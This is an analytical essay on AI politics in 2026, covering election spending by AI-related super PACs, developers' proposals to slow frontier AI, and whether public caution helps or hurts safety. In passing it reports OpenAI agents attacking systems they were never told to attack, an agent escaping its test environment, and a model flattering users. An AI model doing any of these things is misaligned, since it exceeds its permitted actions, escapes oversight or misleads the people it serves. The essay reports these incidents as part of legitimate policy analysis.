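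| Group | Spending | How its candidates did |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $28.4 million by mid-October | Lost three competitive general-election races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | About $15 million on one primary alone | Four Democrats won; one of five Republicans won |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.2 million by mid-October | All five people it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | $4 million announced | All six people it opposed lost |

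By Gage's count, super PACs favouring regulation spent $44.4 million and those against it spent $27.9 million, so the industry's opponents of regulation lost to a side that had outspent them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a total of over $180 million, including gifts from donors linked to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all such spending makes ordinary voters harder to hear. That objection applies even when a donor wants what most voters want, because the donor still chooses which version of it candidates hear about.

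The biggest fight was over Bores, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use, and did not ask Democrats to vote for lighter AI rules. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed aggressive federal regulation.

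In the general election the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Its largest spending in a close race supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In Kansas the candidate backed by another pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, also lost. The group had run an advertisement that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

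Democrats openly campaigned on hostility to the industry. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found they had aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for Congress and governor.

### What the results say about caution

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but Public First's record suggests that their victory was not a vote for slower AI. Public First backed candidates of both parties for the same reason, and party explains their results much better than AI policy does. All four of its Democrats won, while four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican lost and the Democrat backed by Leading the Future won.

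The perfect record of the groups that opposed the industry's allies is no stronger as evidence. Their eleven defeated targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' success partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Exit polls are consistent with both views. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but voters can call any number of issues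 major, and the question asked about AI and data centres together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most crucial issue, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Politicians can learn little about people's views on AI from votes cast mainly on other issues. A Republican win would not have shown that voters wanted AI to go faster, either.

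Ballot measures avoid this problem because each covers a single issue. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. These places were not typical, since residents usually have to be unhappy before a measure reaches the ballot. Even so, these votes may slow AI more than any safety law has. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity.

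The elections may matter more through the people they put in office. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House. According to Hashim, Democrats have repeatedly signalled that AI is a top priority, and some mentioned it in their victory speeches. Hashim expects a bill with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower limits on state law than Obernolte and Trahan proposed. It would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The bill would set the national standard that companies have said they prefer to a patchwork of state laws, but it would be strict enough to delay their products.

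## Developers' own proposals to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to say that AI should develop more slowly. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies had opposed SB 1047.

In January, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace than he expected would be better for society but would take coordination. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, on the same panel, said he would also prefer more time. He doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with rival countries, and argued for denying them advanced chips instead. That would leave a slowdown mainly to companies like his and Hassabis's, which he thought could work it out. Days later Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended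 it more for its remedies than its warnings.

By mid-July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a detailed case for regulating the most capable models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Meanwhile, the US government had shown it could delay a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its two most advanced models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers.

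On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

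The copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared their employers' reaction, but the letter was not a protest against management. According to the trade blog SmarterX, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

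Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who can find problems but do not slow development by themselves. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman favoured safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

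*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

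The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, a 60-day rule would require its researchers to keep using older models to build new ones until 30 April. The rule would not stop the company from selling the new model in the meantime, so the public might notice no difference at first. The effect would come later, because each generation of models would be built with less help from the one before.

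Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says it could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown. In the project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait postpones them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout. The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two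 or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is generous for a bill that Congress has not passed. But it leaves out any extension by the agency and any model that the government blocks.

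Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: labs should agree on limits, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor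 what the models do.

A limit on capability needs a way to measure it, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss

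A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same as picking at random from eight tokens. Better models score lower, so a limit would forbid training a model to a perplexity below a set threshold until the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

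On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. The aim, according to Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to write code or solve science problems. Companies could easily game it, and it would push them to focus more on reinforcement learning, where they could keep improving a model without changing its score.

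Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the speed of the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap (12 ÷ 0.52), with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, and thinks the result might not carry over to companies working under one.

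### What the public would get

| Proposal | Size of the delay | Who would enforce it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, January | None stated | Nobody named | Rivals slow down too |
| Employees' letter, July | None yet | The US government, working with other countries | Someone first develops the tools |
| Amodei, September | An extra year or two, as a hope | Companies and democratic governments, then perhaps an international agreement | Other developers join; Anthropic admits evaluators regardless |
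| Amodei, November | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build others, or longer | A government agency | Congress passes a law; Anthropic waits 14 days regardless |
| Altman and Brockman, November | None stated | Nobody named | Labs agree on limits and show safeguards before passing each one |

The proposals are closest to public opinion on human control, which about 8 in 10 Americans rate as very important. They also include outside evaluators, in line with the large majority who want independent experts to test AI for safety.

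Both November proposals include precaution, since they would hold back a model that its developer could not show to be safe enough. Anthropic had asked for much of the precaution to be taken out of SB 1047, but its chief executive now wants the government to be able to stop a model in advance. Altman and Brockman's version is harder to judge, because a company that decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate may never have to wait. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if an outside body judges the safeguards, but OpenAI has not said that one would.

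It is harder to say whether the proposals would satisfy the majority who think AI is developing too fast. Pollsters did not ask how much slower development should be, and many of these people might not consider two months a slowdown.

The developers' proposals include almost nothing to protect jobs. Amodei's September essay lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but none of his three steps or five legislative principles deals with it, and neither do OpenAI's two. Slower progress would help workers indirectly by giving them more time, but on Lifland's estimate, a paralegal who needs two years to retrain would gain five months at most.

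### The reasons developers give

Amodei attributes his change of mind to two technical developments, not to public opinion. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. OpenAI's reasons were similar. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

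These texts do mention the public in other ways. Amodei says that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. According to The Decoder, Amodei had gone further in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling public concern justified and rejecting the idea that the industry merely had an image problem. Calling that concern justified does not, however, make public demand his reason for slowing down.

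The leaders may have felt more public pressure than they admit, since they were writing in an election year. But their stated reason determines when the slowdown would end. If researchers found a reliable way to monitor AI next spring, the case for OpenAI's first limit would disappear, even if most people still wanted more time for schools and workplaces to adapt.

### Capture, China and the charge of hypocrisy

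Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

It is reasonable to suspect that the plan would protect leading companies. A rich company can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new one, and an agreed slowdown could keep the current leader ahead. But parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. The waiting period would also mainly delay companies with the strongest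 models, and weaker rivals could use the time to catch up.

In November, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can protect its lead by restricting chip exports.

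That answer might work if a delay of a few months is enough, since that could fit within the American lead. Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower work, far longer than the lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. Amodei would see such a pause as giving authoritarian governments an advantage. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, and neither can yet prove his view.

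Other critics object that these companies keep building what they say is dangerous. OpenAI wants AI to do a significant share of its research by March 2028, while the employees' letter calls for the power to slow that kind of automation. "You're asking the government to save you from yourself," said Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, whose strategy is to stay near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that this also drives rivals to build faster.

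OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. Anthropic's 14-day wait looks like a smaller sacrifice. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors therefore do not seem to have expected the wait to do much damage.

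### Why one company cannot do it alone

The companies' main defence is that a developer that pauses alone gains very little time. Suppose the leading company would finish a dangerous model in January and its closest rival would finish one in March. If only the leader waits six months, the first dangerous model arrives in March instead of January, a delay of two months. In general, the delay is the leader's wait or its lead over the closest rival, whichever is shorter. A company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay the first dangerous model at all by waiting, though it does avoid causing an accident itself.

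Companies also have an incentive not to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. For example, two companies might get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

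The government could change this by taking more than 1 point from any company that raced, so that slowing down would score higher in both cases. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it doesn't follow on its own. Companies may also need the government's permission to cooperate. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

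But the argument doesn't justify refusing a delay shorter than the leader's lead, or refusing steps that have little downside, such as admitting evaluators. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also respond to each other's restraint. Pachocki published figures that helped OpenAI's competitors, and less than two weeks later Kaplan published Anthropic's, though no law required either to do so. However, sharing a chart is far easier than delaying a product, and neither company has offered to match the other's delays day for day.

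## Does majority caution refute the claim that public input threatens safety?

In 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, moving towards a view that most Americans already held. This does not show that the public had judged safety correctly, or that its input cannot be a threat. People who call public input a threat may mean that the public would lower safety standards, that it cannot judge technical risks, or that its caution would target the wrong dangers or backfire. Majority caution is evidence against the first claim but has little bearing on the second. It does not count against the third, which is about a public that is already cautious.

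### Who makes the claim

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes and rejects a "technocratic critique" of public input, which holds that non-experts would make poor decisions because AI is complex and hard to understand.

Critics of public participation usually make a slightly different argument. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, is "morally myopic", and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. Only the charge of myopia comes close to a claim about safety, because it implies that popular decisions would overlook things that matter. Himmelreich would not shut the public out, since he wants to make the government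 bodies that carry out decisions more democratic.

The political philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* makes a broader argument, not about AI, that citizens have a right to competent government and that epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, may provide it better than democracy. The book's summary calls democracy "the rule of the ignorant and the irrational". His earlier paper, *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, is more tentative, arguing that restricting the vote would probably have better consequences but that "we do not know for sure".

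In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI developer Amodei criticises theorists who think an AI takeover is inevitable, saying that people who do not build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat stories turn out wrong. He criticises the public more mildly, calling its backlash against AI "unfocused" because much of it concerns issues such as data centres' water use. He also says he is encouraged that the public understands AI's risks and wants them addressed.

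Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes AI chips rather than leading models. He told Axios, in *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger. TechSpot quotes him saying that pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI "safer". Nvidia would also sell many chips as a result of those investments.

The objection in these statements is that the public is ignorant or that its fears are misplaced, not that it would ask for less safety. A poll showing that people are cautious does not answer either objection.

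### Would the public lower safety standards?

On pace and regulation, the evidence suggests that public input would favor safety. Majorities in the United States, Britain and Australia say AI is moving too fast, and majorities in a dozen mostly wealthy countries would accept slower development in return for effective rules. Where lawmakers considered such rules, as with SB 1047 in California, the public wanted stricter rules than what became law, and following public opinion would have meant more testing before release.

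People sometimes ask for less caution in how a product behaves. ChatGPT users gave high ratings to a flattering model and later protested until OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Participants in OpenAI's collective alignment study, who were not protesters, also wanted looser rules on political messages tailored to individuals.

So the difference comes partly from what people are asked. People asked whether companies should test powerful models first will think of the disasters that tests might prevent, and have no reason to think of anything they would lose. When they rate a reply, they get the benefit at once, and any harm comes later or to somebody else. If this explanation is right, support for caution should weaken when people can see what they would personally lose by it. The British poll that linked speed to staying at the frontier fits this explanation, since caution led by only four points.

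The claim about standards is therefore false for majorities' requests about pace and regulation, and partly true for requests about products. Even requests about products can reduce safety only if somebody acts on them, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it chose to train on users' ratings and trust them over its own testers' doubts. Input that favours a less safe product is most dangerous when the company receiving it profits from following it.

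### Can the public judge technical risk?

A cautious public may still be unable to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a public that distrusts AI says "wait" to all 100. It will be right about all 5 dangerous models, but its answer gives no information about any particular model, because the chance that the model is dangerous is still 5%.

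Public caution is informative only if people express it more often about dangerous models than about safe ones. If they said "wait" to 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones, the chance that a model they wanted to delay was dangerous would be

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.073

or about 7%. That is a little better than 5%, but a competent laboratory test should do far better.

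American polls give some reason to doubt that public opinion follows the danger closely. In February 2026, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September 64% told AP-NORC the same about AI in the United States. The majority stayed almost the same size even though the two developments that changed Amodei's mind about pace, faster self-improvement and the attack by OpenAI's agents, happened between those polls. However, the questions differed, and neither could show whether people had gone from thinking AI was advancing too fast to thinking it was advancing much too fast.

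One defence of public judgement is that large groups can be wiser than their members. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine its best-known mathematical version, Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with a correct answer, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

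P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. With 10,001 voters who are each right only 51% of the time, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right 49% of the time, the same crowd is right only about 2% of the time. A large electorate magnifies a slight tendency to be wrong just as effectively as a slight tendency to be right.

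The theorem also requires voters' errors to be independent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives reasons to doubt this in *Laws of Fear*, which describes biases that push many people toward the same errors about risk. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and they overlook the new risks that an intervention can create. If one frightening news story reaches forty million people, their opinions afterwards are not fully independent. Experts can share errors too, especially if they trained together and work for the same few companies.

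Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but there may not be one to how much of that risk is worth accepting for faster drug research, and knowing how to train a model does not settle that second question. They similarly distinguish the technical problem of getting an AI system to follow constraints from the normative problem of choosing them.

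*Democratic AI is Possible* likewise concedes that non-experts should not make technical decisions, any more than they should diagnose patients. But it argues that many decisions about AI are about values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with the help of teaching and expert advice. Brennan would dispute this, because he thinks research shows that deliberation tends to make people more biased and irrational. Even if an assembly succeeded, that would not show that the 2,000 people who answer a phone poll understand the risks, because they have not spent several weekends with experts as the assembly's members have.

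But in the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. People can want this testing without technical knowledge, and most are not asking to make the technical judgments themselves.

Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, argues that Brennan's case for leaving decisions to those who know most confuses competence with trustworthiness, and that rule by the knowledgeable might not reduce people's exposure to undue risk. The objection applies with some force to AI companies, where the engineer who understands a model best may also own shares that will rise when it goes on sale.

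Public input could still threaten safety in the future. If people are cautious because AI is unfamiliar or because they dislike technology companies, their caution could fade for reasons unrelated to safety. In Australia, AI users were much less likely than non-users to say AI was moving "too fast". A country that had come to rely on AI doctors might vote against switching off a model that testers had found to be dangerous, much as GPT-4o's admirers fought to keep that model. So far, general concern has stayed level in Pew's American surveys, even as chatbot use rose from a third of adults to a half. But the polls do not guarantee that the majority will favour caution when it is most needed.

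### How caution could make AI less safe

People who think public caution would backfire can accept every poll showing that majorities want slower AI development and argue that this preference is the problem. Their best argument is that delay can let less careful developers take the lead.

Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy on this basis. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the rest did not, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation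 "has not yet arisen".

Whether waiting helps depends on how likely a careless rival is to get there first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's next model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if released now and 4% after six more months of work, while a careless rival's model would have a 20% chance. If *s* is the probability that the rival overtakes during those six months, and only the first such model matters, the risk after waiting is

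0.04 × (1 − *s*) + 0.20 × *s*

This is below 10%, making waiting safer, as long as the rival's chance of overtaking, *s*, is below 0.375. If *s* is higher, waiting is more dangerous.

Most people who want caution are asking for rules, and a rule that binds every American company prevents a careless one from overtaking a cautious one. It does not bind foreign rivals, chiefly Chinese ones. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", though by September he was calling for slower progress himself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Even Lifland, who would pause AI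 research as soon as possible, would resume it if talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

Strict rules can also discourage companies from finding out how dangerous their models are. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's old policy had this flaw. Declaring that a model had passed a capability threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A law that stopped development at the first bad test result would similarly give companies a reason to run tests that are less likely to reveal danger. The obvious remedy is to have outsiders run the tests, and most Americans say they want this.

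Slower AI development could delay medical treatments. Amodei says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If a future treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, a three-month delay would mean 2,500 more deaths. A three-month pause in AI development might delay the treatment by less than that, because new drugs also spend years in clinical trials, but we can't assume that the pause would cause no deaths. But Amodei also calls building AI too fast "reckless" in the same essay.

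Public fear may also focus on the wrong things. Amodei thinks people are right to worry about jobs but wrong to worry about water, and that banning data centres would not address the real concerns. Such a ban may slow AI a little, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike without requiring tests of either. Time spent on local building permits also leaves legislators less time for a law on biological weapons.

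But the public's fears differ from what its critics would predict. *Laws of Fear* describes probability neglect, which leads people to fix on the worst case however unlikely it is. If that bias dominated opinion on AI, most people should expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, but only 22% of Americans told YouGov they did. Worry about jobs isn't purely selfish, either. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which 64% expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, while only 14% were worried about their current job. Worrying about jobs also doesn't stop people from caring about larger dangers, since about 8 in 10 Americans rate human control of AI as very important.

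Warnings about AI might backfire too. Huang said in May 2026 that predictions of an AI apocalypse would backfire, though the people making them meant well (Ma, 2026). Amodei argues that some of the least sensible voices in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a political backlash inevitable. By 2025, he says, enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. But Pew's measure of public concern stayed level from August 2023 onwards, so the backlash he describes seems to have happened among politicians, not the public.

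### The right to refuse a risk

All the arguments so far depend on how accurate public opinion is as a forecast. Another defence of public caution is that people are entitled to refuse a risk they would bear, even if they can't forecast it precisely.

Suppose a landlord wants to store gas cylinders in the basement of a block of flats. A tenant may object even if she has no idea how likely an explosion is. Showing that his estimate is better than hers might persuade her, but that alone does not entitle the landlord to overrule her, because she would share the danger and has not agreed to it.

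*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) argues that other people usually impose the environmental risks that frighten us, and that our indignation leads us to overreact. The public may well exaggerate the danger of AI because it is angry with developers. That is a reason to check the public's estimate of the danger, but it does not give developers permission to impose the risk.

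The argument that people may refuse a risk imposed on them is harder to apply to a whole society. If every person could refuse, one objector could stop any technology, so in practice a majority has to decide. Its refusal then binds people who would have accepted the risk, such as a cancer patient who hopes AI will find a treatment and did not consent to the delay. The argument therefore depends on treating an imposed danger as worse than a withheld benefit. Many people accept that, but someone who counts only lives saved and lost will not.

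Steingrüber and Baum examine a related argument for letting the public choose the rules that AI models follow. Apart from better results, they think the most promising reason to do so is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion. This argument succeeds only if a model's rules can coerce its users, the coercion would be illegitimate, a democratic process could justify it, and rule by experts could not prevent it. The first condition is doubtful for a chatbot's tone, because a user who dislikes it can often switch to another chatbot. Switching does not protect anyone from a disaster that another company's model causes, so consent is a better argument for public influence over dangerous releases than over chatbot personalities.

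But a right to refuse does not make the refusal safe. The tenants might insist on moving the cylinders to a shed beside a school. Consent helps determine who may decide, but whether their decision reduces the danger is still a factual question.

### A rule that works in one direction

One option is a one-way rule, under which public input could raise the minimum safety standard but never lower it. This would make use of public caution without trusting public judgement completely. If the current minimum is *F* and the public asks for *R*, the new minimum is the higher of the two, max(*F*, *R*). The rule would keep the benefits of majority caution and guard against a future majority that wants weaker standards.

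If the public asks for three more months of testing before a powerful model goes on sale, the rule accepts the request because it raises the floor. Waiting will usually be safer, but not if a careless rival is likely to use the three months to overtake the developer. The rule also sets no limit on the wait. If a scare raises it to two years and later evidence shows that two months would do, no public request could shorten it. Someone else, such as a regulator, would need the power to do so, or the increase would need to expire unless lawmakers renewed it.

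If users ask for a chatbot that praises them more, and the floor limits flattery, the rule blocks any change that would breach that limit but allows a warmer tone within it. However, the rule protects people only from dangers that someone has already thought to measure. It might not have helped in April 2025, because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so there was no floor on flattery for users' ratings to lower.

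Suppose a system that reads hospital scans saves 30 lives a year by finding cancers that doctors would have missed, but its false alarms lead to operations in which 5 people die each year. After a newspaper reports the 5 deaths, a majority wants a ban. If the floor is a limit on deaths that the system causes, a ban raises the floor and the rule allows it, although a net 25 more people would die each year. If the floor counts all avoidable deaths, a ban lowers the floor and the rule does not allow it.

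The two definitions give opposite answers, so the rule only moves expert judgement into the decision about what counts as safer. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes this objection to strong forms of precaution in general. Sunstein argues that every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps "leads in no direction at all".

Sunstein supports some precaution. In another article, on what he calls a paralysing principle, he accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster makes sense as a kind of insurance. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposes replacing the general precautionary principle with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, and paying close attention to costs and benefits.

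Limiting the one-way rule in the same way would fix the medical case. The scan reader doesn't risk a catastrophe, so regulators would weigh the 30 lives against the 5 and keep the scan reader. But the narrower rule would no longer cover the flattering chatbot, which harms people one at a time. Regulators would have to weigh that case too, and might still refuse the users' request. The narrower rule also wouldn't settle whether to slow the release if both choices risked catastrophe, one from a hurried model and the other from a careless rival.

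The rule needs an exception for such cases. Steingrüber and Baum mention hybrid arrangements in which the public supplies reasons and experts add missing ones or veto some of them. A similar arrangement would accept a request for more caution unless experts could show that granting it would increase the risk. Much would then depend on who held the veto. A developer could claim that almost any costly delay would help a careless rival, and outsiders would struggle to check that claim. An independent body could demand evidence on points such as how close the rival was and how much safer the extra months would make the model. It could also publish its reasons whenever it refused a request for caution.

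## Do developers discount public caution selectively?

A rule that lets the public raise safety standards works only if someone considers requests for caution fairly, and for now developers mostly decide which requests to act on. Developers discount caution selectively if they give it less weight than an equally well-supported wish for something else.

A fair test compares how one developer responded to two pieces of public or user input of similar quality, one favoring caution and one favoring something else. The comparison covers how fast the company responded, how much it changed course and what reason it gave. Ignoring a cautious poll is weak evidence of selectivity by itself, because the company may ignore other kinds of public input too.

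| Case and company | Request for caution, and the response | Other request, and the response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rules, Anthropic, 2023 | Stricter rules on misuse: trained a test model on them | Looser rules on professional advice: trained the same test model on them | No difference |
| Chatbot rules, OpenAI, 2025 | Notice indirect signs of suicidal intent: not among the requests it held back | Tailored political messages: refused; erotica: deferred | More receptive to caution |
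| GPT-4o, OpenAI, 2025 | Stop the flattery: restored the older version in about four days and admitted a mistake | Bring back GPT-4o: restored it for subscribers in five days | No clear difference |
| State laws, OpenAI, 2024–2026 | Poll majorities for SB 1047: opposed it and asked for federal rules | None comparable | Too thin |
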